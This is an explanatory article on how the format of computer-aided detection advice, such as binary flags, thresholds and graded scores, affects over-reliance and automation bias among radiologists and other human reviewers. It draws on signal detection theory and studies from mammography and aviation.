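# How the format of automated advice affects over-reliance by human reviewers

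## Reviewers, automated advice and over-reliance: the basic concepts

In many decisions about individual cases, a computer program now analyses the case and gives advice, and a person looks at the same case, sees the advice and decides. Radiologists read many X-rays in this way, and some airport screeners search checked baggage with similar software. The program is the aid, and the person is the reviewer, whom radiologists call a reader. Over-reliance means following the aid when the reviewer should not have. Most studies measure it as the share of wrong advice that reviewers follow, although researchers dispute whether that is the right measure. How often reviewers over-rely on an aid depends on its quality and their experience. It may also depend on the format of the advice, which a designer can change without changing the algorithm.

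### One mammogram, four formats

Suppose a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms, shows a small dense patch near one edge. A computer-aided detection (CAD) program, which marks places in an image that may contain an abnormality, has given the patch an internal score. The program's designers choose whether and how to show that score to the radiologist.

The program may use a binary flag, drawing a box around the patch only if the internal score passes a threshold. The box shows the radiologist where to look, but not how far the score exceeded the threshold.

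It may instead print "62 out of 100" beside the patch. This is a graded score, which could also be shown as a colour or as a heat map over the whole image. Unlike the box, the score shows how strong the evidence is, but the radiologist has to interpret it. Unless the developer has calibrated the scale, 62 does not mean a 62% chance of cancer, and the radiologist has to learn from experience what such a score usually indicates.

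The program may instead suggest category 4 on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to rate how suspicious a breast image is. Category 4 means a suspicious finding that normally calls for a biopsy. An ordered category is coarser than a score out of 100, but it uses the reviewer's own terms. Because she has to choose a category herself, she can adopt the program's suggestion unchanged.

Finally, the screen may show no advice until the radiologist clicks on the patch. This on-demand display differs from the other formats in its timing, since the advice may still appear as a box, a number or a category. A designer can therefore choose how finely to express the advice independently of when to show it.

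### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Comparing formats requires a way to score decisions. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory* lecture notes introduce the usual one with the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour on a CT scan. If there is a tumour, she scores a hit if she says yes and a miss if she says no. If there is no tumour, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of targets that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that she reports as targets. The same four outcomes apply to the aid, which can be right or wrong both when it flags a case and when it does not.

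Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate measures skill on its own. A radiologist who called every woman back for further tests would have a hit rate of 100% and no skill. Signal detection theory separates skill from readiness to say yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the model behind it. Each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence, such as how suspicious a patch looks. Targets give more evidence on average than non-targets, but the two distributions overlap. The reviewer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms, so a reviewer can get more hits with fewer false alarms only if the distributions overlap less.

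Two numbers describe this picture. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point where the two curves cross. Both follow from the observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell targets from non-targets. The reviewer leans towards yes when c is negative and towards no when it is positive.

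In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the hit rate is 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and c is −½ × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. If these were one radiologist's results, a stricter colleague might report 69.15% of cancers and raise false alarms on 6.68% of healthy women. Her z values would be 0.5 and −1.5, so her d′ would also be 2, but her c would be +0.5. The first radiologist finds far more cancers, but the two are equally good at telling cancers from healthy tissue and differ only in how much evidence they require before reporting one.

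The same thing can happen to a single radiologist when she starts using an aid. If the boxes only make her readier to say yes, her hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise, and d′ stays the same. Reporting only the hit rate would make it look as if her detection had improved.

The word "sensitivity" has two meanings in this literature. Clinical papers use it for the hit rate, and use "specificity" for the share of non-targets that the reviewer correctly rejects. Psychologists use "sensitivity" for d′. The two radiologists above have clinical sensitivities of 93% and 69% but the same d′.

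Many studies ask reviewers for a rating, from "certainly not a target" to "certainly a target", instead of a yes or no. The researcher can treat each step on the scale as a possible criterion and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for all of them. The area under the resulting curve, the AUC, is the chance that the reviewer would pick out the target if she saw one target and one non-target side by side. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92. The AUC has a practical advantage over d′. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally wide. Researchers can check those conditions with ratings but not with yes-or-no answers.

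### Automation bias and its two errors

All of these measures average over cases, so they can hide over-reliance. The concept of automation bias isolates it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Researchers first described it in aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, divides it into two errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong directive or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not detect it.

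Skitka also measured both. Eighty undergraduates worked at a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could err and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for those without one. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and participants followed it 3.92 times on average. Just under a quarter followed it all six times.

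The omission result is persuasive because the comparison group shows how often people miss things without an aid. The commission errors can have no such baseline, because people without the aid received no directives to follow, so the figure of 3.92 describes one situation and does not measure an effect. The participants were students with nothing at stake. Everyone with the aid saw the same kind of message, so the experiment cannot show which format is safer. Participants believed the aid could be wrong, and estimated its accuracy at about 82% when it was actually 94%. Those with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses in 100 overall, against 83.7 for those without it, so an aid can improve overall performance while making its users worse in the cases where it fails.

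Radiologists also make the omission error. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed and so left unmarked, their median hit rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The sample is small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic, where such errors are much rarer. The direction of the effect agrees with the flight experiment.

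### Compliance, reliance and the everyday word

Researchers who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms use different terms for these behaviours. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes compliance from reliance, and Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek define both terms in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (2014). Compliance is doing what an alarm calls for when it sounds, and reliance is refraining from action as long as the alarm is silent. The term "reliance" can cause confusion because here it covers only the response to silence. In this vocabulary, a radiologist who investigates every box is highly compliant, and one who never looks twice at an unmarked image is highly reliant.

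Separating compliance with alarms from reliance on silence is useful because the threshold of a binary flag affects them in opposite ways. A low threshold produces many false alarms and few misses, which makes alarms less informative and silence more so. A high threshold does the reverse. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (2007), tested this on student pilots, who did a steering task while an imperfect alert warned them of other aircraft. In one experiment the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events; in another, with a lower threshold, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. With more false alarms the pilots complied less, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They also steered better, presumably because they could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent.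 The separation is not always this clear, since Manzey and colleagues cite several experiments in which false alarms also changed how people responded to silence.

In everyday speech, reliance means depending on the aid at all, whether it sounds or stays silent. Lawmakers use the word in this broad sense. Under the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers are to supply high-risk systems in such a way that the people who oversee them can remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act equates with automation bias. Over-reliance in this sense covers both of Skitka's errors, so it includes excessive compliance as well as excessive reliance in the alarm researchers' sense. For a binary flag the possibilities are these:

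| The aid | The truth | Reviewer follows the aid | Reviewer goes against the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the case | Target | Hit | Miss (under-reliance) |
| Flags the case | No target | False alarm (over-reliance, commission error) | Correct rejection |
| Stays silent | Target | Miss (over-reliance, omission error) | Hit |
| Stays silent | No target | Correct rejection | False alarm (under-reliance) |

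Alarm researchers call following the aid "compliance" in the top two rows of the table and "reliance" in the bottom two. A reviewer's hit rate cannot reveal over-reliance unless one knows what the aid displayed, because a miss may come from trusting an aid that raised no flag or from dismissing a correct flag. The remedies for these two errors are nearly opposite.

### An example aid

As a numerical example, a hypothetical aid gives every case a score. Scores for non-targets are normally distributed with mean 0 and scores for targets with mean 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The aid's d′ is therefore 2.5 and its AUC is about 0.96.

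To turn the score into a binary flag, the designer has to pick a threshold. With a threshold of 1.28, the aid would flag about 889 of 1,000 cases with a target and 100 of 1,000 without one, and it would miss the other 111 targets. Its criterion c is 0.03, which is close to neutral. A different threshold would change these counts but leave d′ at 2.5, because the threshold affects what the aid displays, not how well it can distinguish targets from non-targets. The flag also hides differences in score. Cases that score 1.3 and 4 get the same box, while a case that scores 1.2 gets none, although it is almost indistinguishable from the one at 1.3.

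Suppose a radiologist with a d′ of 2 uses such an aid, and her evidence is independent of the aid's. If she saw the aid's full score and weighed it perfectly against her own impression, their combined d′ would be √(2² + 2.5²), or about 3.2. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, she would find 76% of the targets alone, the aid would find 89%, and the two together would find 97%. Independence is a generous assumption, since a faint cancer is probably hard for both to detect. Even so, a reviewer with a good aid should do clearly better than either alone.

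### Accurate software, small gains

Good older computer-aided detection (CAD) systems for mammography marked about 90% of breast cancers, with about one false mark for every two images. By about 2010, radiologists were reading roughly three quarters of American mammograms with such software, usually consulting it after first reading the images themselves. Freer and Ulissey (2001), in *Screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, followed 12,860 patients at a community breast centre and found that CAD raised the number of detected cancers by about 20%. Other studies found little or no benefit, and Fenton, Abraham, Taplin and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of computer-aided detection in community mammography practice*, found more false alarms. Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled the evidence in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* and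 found that a second radiologist improved screening more than CAD did.

In several studies, the software marked a large share of the cancers that radiologists had missed, up to 77%. Much of this potential benefit was lost when radiologists decided whether to act on the marks. Nishikawa and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that radiologists acted on a correct mark only about 30% of the time.

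This puzzle is specific to one generation of software, and newer systems can improve screening. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women described by Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Clinical sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, while specificity was the same in both groups. But the trial compared two whole ways of organising the work, so it cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from how the advice appeared on the screen.

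For correct prompts, the 30% figure shows the opposite of over-reliance, because the radiologists dismissed advice that they should have taken. In the eye-tracking study, however, readers trusted the absence of a prompt too much. A binary flag could plausibly encourage both errors. Where cancer is rare, nearly all marks are false, so radiologists get into the habit of dismissing them, and since every box looks the same, nothing on the screen distinguishes the few that deserve a second look. An image without a mark also doesn't show whether the score was far below the threshold or just short of it. Getting radiologists to follow the aid more often would then reduce the first error but make the second worse. They need a way to tell good advice from bad, and how much a binary flag can help with that depends first on where the designer sets its threshold.

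## Binary flags: setting the threshold

The example aid, whose scores average 0 for non-targets and 2.5 for targets, shows what each setting of the threshold costs. Suppose it runs on 10,000 cases, of which 100 contain a target:

| Threshold | Targets flagged | Targets missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 2 | 3,055 | 3% |
| 1.28 | 89 | 11 | 993 | 8% |
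| 2.0 | 69 | 31 | 225 | 23% |
| 3.0 | 31 | 69 | 13 | 70% |

Raising the threshold from 1.28 to 2.0 removes about three quarters of the false flags but misses 20 more targets. Lowering it to 0.5 catches nine of the eleven targets missed at 1.28 but adds about 2,000 false flags. Researchers call a low threshold liberal and a high one conservative. Wickens and Colcombe say that alarm designers typically choose a liberal threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

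### Positive predictive value and prevalence

The last column of the table is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really contain a target. It depends on the threshold, but also on prevalence, the share of all cases that contain a target, and the designer has no control over that. With the threshold at 1.28, the example aid flags roughly 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets. In 1,000 cases, those two rates produce very different flags:

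| Prevalence | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | Positive predictive value | Targets among unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% | 0.1% |

A flag that is right nine times in ten when half the cases contain a target will be wrong eleven times in twelve when only 1% of cases contain one, though the absence of a flag becomes more trustworthy. Researchers often test aids on sets in which a third or a half of the cases contain a target, because they would otherwise need many thousands of cases. A reviewer who learns how far to trust the flag on such a set will misjudge it in ordinary work.

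The prevalence of cancer in breast screening is lower than the prevalence in the bottom row. In *CARS*, an AuntMinnie news report, CAD researcher Robert Nishikawa puts it at five in 1,000 women screened. Older CAD made one false mark for every two images, so a radiologist who reads 1,000 images, five of which show a cancer, sees about 500 false marks and at most five correct ones. About 1 mark in 100 is therefore correct at best. Counting by woman instead of by image would not improve the ratio, because a standard examination has four images.

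Prevalence affects how well reviewers search as well as how often the aid's flags are correct. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, asked 24 lay volunteers to look for a cancer that the experimenters had pasted into real mammograms. The volunteers missed 0.7% of the cancers when half the images contained one, and 10.2% when 2% did. People who rarely see a target give up the search sooner and require more evidence before they say yes. Reviewers therefore most need help when targets are rare, which is also when nearly all of the aid's flags are false.

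### Following the mark and searching less

A mark on an image draws the eye, and a reviewer who has checked the marked areas may feel that her search is done. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tracked the eyes of 47 novices who looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In one experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. They improved detection overall, but participants missed unmarked targets more often than people without the aid did. In a second experiment, the marks helped participants identify items instead of locating them, and had no clear benefit or harm. In both experiments, participants with the aid looked at a smaller part of the image. The eye movements make the explanation convincing, though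 finding a T among Ls is very different from finding a tumour.

Kunar and colleagues came closer to the medical task. In their later experiments, a red box served as the aid's mark. It surrounded the target in 60% of the images that had one, appeared in the wrong place in 20% and did not appear in the other 20%. It also appeared on about a quarter of the images without a target. The volunteers knew that the box could be wrong. In one experiment they looked for a single known cancer, in another for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. With cancers in 2% of the images, their error rates were these:

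| | Box on the target | Box elsewhere | No box | Separate group without an aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, one known cancer | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% | 10.2% |
| Misses, cancers among eight masses | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% | 20.0% |
| False alarms, eight masses | n/a | 47.0% | 32.2% | 13.1% |

The top row is the best evidence in these experiments that a flag can make people perform worse than no flag. On images where the aid drew no box, volunteers missed a quarter of the cancers, two and a half times the rate of the group who never had an aid. But the aided volunteers worked through 5,000 low-prevalence images and the unaided group through 1,000, so boredom may explain part of the gap. It was also rational to demand more evidence before reporting a cancer in an image without a box, because only 0.5% of those images (20 of 3,750) contained one, compared with 2% of all images. Kunar and colleagues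 call the effect over-reliance, but the miss rate alone cannot show how much of it was excessive.

The results for the eight masses look different, because a missing box did no visible harm but a misplaced one did. The aided volunteers also raised far more false alarms than the unaided group, even on images with no box. They seem to have become more willing to report a cancer in any image, which would also explain why they missed fewer unboxed cancers than the unaided group. The size of this shift varied, however. In a further experiment with masses in half of the images, false alarms fell to 11% with a box and 7% without. Among the masses they found, people correctly identified cancers as cancers 60% of the time when the box was elsewhere, compared with 74% when there was no box.

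All these volunteers saw one kind of flag with one threshold, so the experiments show how a binary flag can affect a search but not what effect a different threshold would have had. Designers can also change a binary flag's message, and Patterson and Kunar (2024) report in *The message matters* that such changes affect how well people detect cancers.

Radiologists also follow false marks, at least when they are new to the work. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists in Munich read 20 scans of the brain's arteries, with and without commercial AI software that marked suspected aneurysms. The software put a false mark on ten of the scans. The three least experienced readers, residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, rated the falsely marked places as unremarkable in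 19 of 30 readings (63.3%) without the software and 7 of 30 (23.3%) with it. They recommended 9 follow-up MRI scans for these places without the software and 21 with it. Among board-certified radiologists, the share of unremarkable ratings fell from 60.0% to 46.7% with the software, a change that could be due to chance. Among specialists in neuroradiology, it stayed at 63.3%.

The set-up favoured the software, because Kim and colleagues showed the readers five correctly marked examples before the test to build trust, and told them to look at the marks before the original images. With three people in each group, the gradient with experience is suggestive at best. The marks also helped the least experienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. Readers may also follow false marks for reasons that have little to do with attention. Two said they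 would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. A flag leaves a record, and a radiologist who dismisses it may later have to explain why, however experienced they are.

### Learning to dismiss the marks

In mammography, radiologists can make the opposite mistake and fail to act on correct prompts. For *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt, Linver and colleagues (2012) collected 300 film examinations, 234 normal and 66 with a cancer that radiologists had missed in the clinic. Radiologists read the set with and without CAD, and they acted on only about 30% of its correct prompts. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, a news report on the study, CAD nonetheless raised both the hit rate and the recall rate, the share of women whom radiologists call back for further tests.

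Radiologists are usually right to dismiss a CAD mark, which makes the habit hard to criticise. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's community breast centre rejected 97.4% of all marks. If about 99% of marks are false, that is close to the right overall rate, and the difficulty is choosing which few to keep. A radiologist who kept 2.6% of marks at random would act on 2.6% of the correct ones. Nishikawa's readers acted on ten times that share. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different cases, but it suggests that the readers could tell correct marks from false ones to some extent, though not well enough.

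Nishikawa's figure of 30% is more relevant for judging whether a flag adds anything than the 82% found in a British study. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) examined how eight experienced readers used an older CAD system on 10,096 mammograms from 1996. The readers recalled 82% of the cancers that the system had prompted in the right place. However, radiologists had already found about two thirds of those cancers at the original screening, and the new readers looked at the films before they saw any prompts. Many of them would have recalled these women anyway. Nishikawa's team deliberately chose cancers that radiologists had overlooked.

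The thresholds in Gilbert and colleagues' system gave detection rates of about 85% for masses and 98% for calcifications (tiny calcium deposits), with 2.5 false marks per four-film examination. As a result, 64% of the normal cases carried at least one prompt. Readers recalled 7% of these women and 2% of those without a prompt. The display was not strictly binary, because the system drew a larger prompt where its evidence was stronger. For masses, readers recalled 5% of the normal cases with small prompts and 10% of those with large ones. Among cancers, they recalled 71% and 94%. Prompt size made no clear difference to recall for cancers that showed only as calcifications.

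The study cannot show whether the prompts persuaded the readers, because it had no comparison group that saw the same films with smaller prompts or none. A patch of tissue that the software marks will often look suspicious to a radiologist even without a prompt.

Radiologists who "ignore" a mark may never look at it, or may look and decide against it. Reading times suggest the second. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, timed ten radiologists on 1,832 mammograms during ordinary weekend work with an older CAD system. Reading time was 4.35% longer for each additional mark, after adjustment for the number of images, the BI-RADS category and breast density, although they had expected radiologists to skip the marks when there were many. Complicated images may attract both more marks and more attention, so the marks need not have caused all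 of the delay, but the result is still evidence against the idea that radiologists have stopped looking at them.

This helps to explain why a flag with a poor positive predictive value was useful to Kunar's volunteers but of little use to Nishikawa's radiologists. In the experiment with one known cancer at low prevalence, only 60 of the 1,250 boxes, or 5%, surrounded a target, yet the volunteers missed far fewer targets inside a box than outside one. Kunar and colleagues had chosen cancers that were easy to recognise when looked at directly, so the volunteers could quickly tell whether a box contained one. A radiologist who checks a mark on a faint density may still be unsure afterwards, and can then rely only on her experience that such marks are nearly always false. A binary flag helps reviewers find targets they have not looked at, but it helps much less with targets they have looked at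 and cannot identify, because the box gives them no further evidence.

### More cancers found, or only more recalls

A study from Florence shows how easily a shift in criterion can be mistaken for better detection. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, gave 19 screening radiologists 120 sets of mammograms that the local programme had originally reported as negative. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 31 of these women within the next two years. The radiologists first read the set unaided, then read it again one or two weeks later with paper printouts of an older CAD system's marks. The system placed an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the healthy women at least once.

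With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 248 of 589 readings (42%), compared with 190 (32%) without it. Ciatto and colleagues concluded that CAD had a considerable favourable effect. Needless recalls also rose, from 287 (17%) to 405 (24%) of 1,691 readings.

The formulas for d′ and c distinguish between the two possible explanations. The z values for hits and false alarms are −0.46 and −0.96 without CAD, and −0.20 and −0.71 with it.

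d′ without CAD = −0.46 + 0.96 ≈ 0.50; with CAD = −0.20 + 0.71 ≈ 0.51

c without CAD = ½ × (0.46 + 0.96) = 0.71; with CAD = ½ × (0.20 + 0.71) ≈ 0.45

Discrimination barely moves, while the criterion falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation. On this calculation, the radiologists found more cancers because they recalled more women, both with and without cancer. They could have got much the same result without the software by agreeing to be less strict.

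Ciatto and colleagues did not publish these values, which come from pooling their counts over all 19 readers. Pooling readers with different criteria gives a d′ lower than their individual values, and it could hide improvement in a few readers. The d′ is also low because 20 of the 31 cancers showed only minimal signs. For the other 11, which were clearly visible on a second look, the same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.96 without CAD and 1.03 with it, which might be a small real gain.

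The scoring is a more serious limitation. Ciatto and colleagues assumed that CAD could only add recalls, because the manufacturer intended it to prompt a second look, not to make radiologists drop a suspicion. They therefore counted a cancer as found even if the radiologist suspected it at the first reading but not at the second. Under this rule, hits and false alarms could not decrease, which explains part of the fall in c.

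The radiologists did not use it that way. For the cancers the software had left unmarked, they reported a suspicion in 77 of 304 readings (25%) without the printouts and in only 31 of 304 (10%) with them. If the study had counted those 46 losses, the gain of 58 cancer readings would have shrunk to 12 at most. Needless recalls of women without marks would probably have fallen too, so the corrected d′ is unknown. But the headline result leaves out the drop on unmarked cancers, which is the omission error again, this time in practising radiologists.

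### Drifting towards the aid's own setting

Ciatto's system marked nearly everything, and its users recalled more women, but a deep-learning system with a strict threshold had the opposite effect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) selected 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half from women with cancer and half from healthy women. Three breast radiologists read them in pairs and discussed any case that either had flagged, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI scored each examination from 0 to 100. An earlier study had set the threshold for a positive result at 40 so that the AI would correctly clear the same share of healthy women as an average radiologist does in ordinary screening.

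| | Hit rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |

With AI, the radiologists moved towards the AI's operating point on both measures. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. At the first stage of reading, the radiologists changed 168 assessments from positive to negative after seeing the AI's result, and only six from negative to positive. About two thirds of the changes to negative were correct. They were mostly on examinations that had looked only moderately suspicious, and the radiologists rarely gave up a finding that they had rated 4 or 5 on a scale like BI-RADS.

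The fall in the hit rate looks like harm and the rise in specificity looks like benefit, so d′ and c are useful here as well. The published counts give a d′ of about 1.33 without AI and 1.75 with it, while c rises from −0.22 to +0.20. The radiologists became both stricter and better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, whereas in Florence only the criterion had clearly moved. Two sources of evidence might be expected to beat one, but the radiologists with AI still did worse than the AI by itself, which had a d′ of about 2.25.

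The bottom row of the table explains some of the movement. The original radiologists had read the very same examinations as part of normal screening, where cancer is rare, and their criterion was far stricter. The study radiologists did not know that half of their cases were cancers, but they probably noticed that there were many and lowered their criterion. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening and did not adapt. What looks like the AI making radiologists too cautious was in part the AI pulling them back to a setting suited to a population they were not reading. (The original readers also knew about earlier biopsies and symptoms, so prevalence was not the only difference.)

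These results cannot be credited to a binary flag alone, because the radiologists also saw each examination's score and a coloured mark, with its own score, on any location that scored 10 or more. The study also had only three radiologists, who all completed the sessions in the same order. Even so, the direction of the results matters for anyone who sets a threshold. If reviewers drift towards the aid's operating point, the threshold affects how cautious they are as well as which cases get a flag.

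The same study shows that flags from newer software are more often correct. At a prevalence of five in 1,000, an AI that flags 69% of cancers and 4% of healthy women has a positive predictive value of about 8%, so about eleven in twelve flags are still false. That value is eight times the 1 in 100 for older CAD, although the AI figure counts examinations and the CAD figure counts marks.

### Choosing a threshold

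Signal detection theory has a rule for an aid that decides alone. It should flag a case when

chance of a target × cost of a miss > chance of no target × cost of a false flag

Both chances depend on the score and on the prevalence, p. For the example aid, the rule works out as

threshold = 1.25 + 0.4 × ln[ (1 − p)/p × cost of a false flag / cost of a miss ]

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the best threshold is 1.25 at 50% prevalence and about 3.1 at 1% prevalence, where the aid would flag only 28% of targets. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false flag, the best threshold at 1% prevalence returns to about 1.25. A hospital can also use the formula to work out how much worse than a false flag its current threshold assumes a miss to be. At 1% prevalence, a threshold of 2.0 is right only if a miss is about 15 times as bad. A threshold of 1.28 implies a ratio of about 92, and a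 threshold of 0.5 implies about 645. People may well have an opinion about these ratios even if they have none about thresholds.

The formula has to use the prevalence among the cases the reviewer will actually see. A threshold tuned on a test set that is half cancers will flag far too many cases in screening. A threshold from ordinary screening will flag too few if a hospital applies it to women whom another program has already picked out as high-risk, which is roughly what Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers faced. Readers also need to get used to the prevalence. Gilbert and colleagues trained theirs for two months on sets in which the share of cancers fell in steps from 25% to 5%, so that they learned to dismiss prompts at a rate closer to the real one.

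A reviewer changes the consequences of both kinds of error. If she dismisses a false flag, she loses time, which Schwartz estimates at about five seconds for the first mark on a mammogram that would otherwise take two minutes. If she follows it, the patient has a needless recall or scan, and Kim's results with residents suggest that this is much more likely with inexperienced reviewers. A low threshold is therefore a worse choice for a department of beginners than for one of specialists, even though beginners may also gain the most from correct flags.

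When the aid misses a target, the reviewer may still find it. How often she does is the quantity designers are most likely to get wrong, because they tend to assume that she searches unflagged cases as well as she did before she had the aid. In the British eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, readers found 71% of the AI's missed cancers when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. Raising the example aid's threshold from 1.28 to 2.0 removes 768 false flags in every 10,000 cases but leaves 20 more targets unflagged. The reviewer misses about 6 of those 20 if she still finds 71%, and about 12 if she finds 39%. (This sets aside the flagged targets that she dismisses, some of which she might accept if flags were right more often.) The study is too small for its figures to be used to set a real threshold, but they show how much the assumption matters. A department can measure its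 own reviewers' rate by checking how often they catch known targets that the aid has left unflagged.

A lower threshold can be better when the reviewer has other work to do. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots steered better with the lower threshold and detected conflicts no worse, and Wickens and Colcombe concluded that its ratio of four false alarms to each miss was worthwhile. A radiologist reading a screening list has no second task and looks at every image whether or not it is marked. Being able to trust an unmarked image is therefore less useful to her, and it may lead her to search that image less carefully.

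The pilots' result also depended on a prevalence that few real settings share. About half of the events in the simulator were genuine conflicts, so even with the lower threshold 42 of 58 alerts were right, a positive predictive value of 72%. With the higher threshold it was 78%. This was a mild test of whether false alarms lead people to disregard alerts. Wickens and Colcombe note that more than half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems are false. In breast screening, nearly all of them are. Wickens and Colcombe also cite earlier work by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person with an alarm outperforms the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. The pilots' result therefore doesn't support a ratio of 4:1 as a general recommendation.

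When targets are rare, there may be no good threshold. In the 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, the example aid either raises hundreds of false flags along with the correct ones or fails to flag a third or more of the targets. Better algorithms reduce this problem, but a large part of it comes from giving scores of 1.3 and 4 the same flag. To test whether reviewers can use the evidence that a single threshold discards, laboratory researchers have compared liberal and conservative flags with displays of the underlying score, and alarm researchers have compared conservative binary alarms with alarms that have several stages.

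## Continuous scores and heat maps: showing how strong the evidence is

A graded score should help a reviewer decide which flags to dismiss. Calculations for the example aid show that the score contains useful information the flag leaves out, but whether people can use that information is less certain.

### What a flag discards

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a piece of evidence is among targets than among non-targets. A ratio of 1 tells the reviewer nothing, a ratio of 10 is fairly strong evidence for a target, and a ratio of 0.1 is equally strong evidence against one. For the example aid, the likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the target curve at x divided by the height of the non-target curve:

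likelihood ratio = exp(−(x − 2.5)²/2) ÷ exp(−x²/2) = exp(2.5(x − 1.25))

At 1.25, halfway between the two averages, the ratio is 1. Each further point of score multiplies it by about 12.

The reviewer multiplies the ratio by the odds of a target before she saw the score. At 10% prevalence those odds are 1 to 9. A score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of about 79, so the odds become 79 to 9 and the chance of a target is about 90%. The same calculation gives the other values in this table:

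| Score | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a target at 50% prevalence | At 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 47% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 53% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 87% | 42% | 6% |
| 3 | 79 | 99% | 90% | 45% |
| Flag (any score above 1.28) | 9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

The bottom row is an average over everything the aid flags. At 10% prevalence, a radiologist who sees only the box should estimate a 50% chance of a target, but the true chance is 11% if the score is 1.3 and 90% if it is 3. If there is no box, she should estimate about 1%, but the true chance is 9% for a case that scored 1.2.

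At 1% prevalence, the aid flags 1,082 of 10,000 cases. Only 44 of these score above 3, and 31 of those 44 contain a target. About 6% of the other 1,038 flags are correct. A radiologist who could see the scores would know to take the 44 high-scoring cases very seriously.

This sounds like a large advantage, but a reviewer who uses a plain flag well can already get most of the benefit of the aid. Suppose the radiologist with a d′ of 2 combines her own independent evidence perfectly with whatever the aid displays:

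| | Alone | With the flag | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at a 10% false-alarm rate | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Hit rate at a 2% false-alarm rate | 48% | 79% | 87% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

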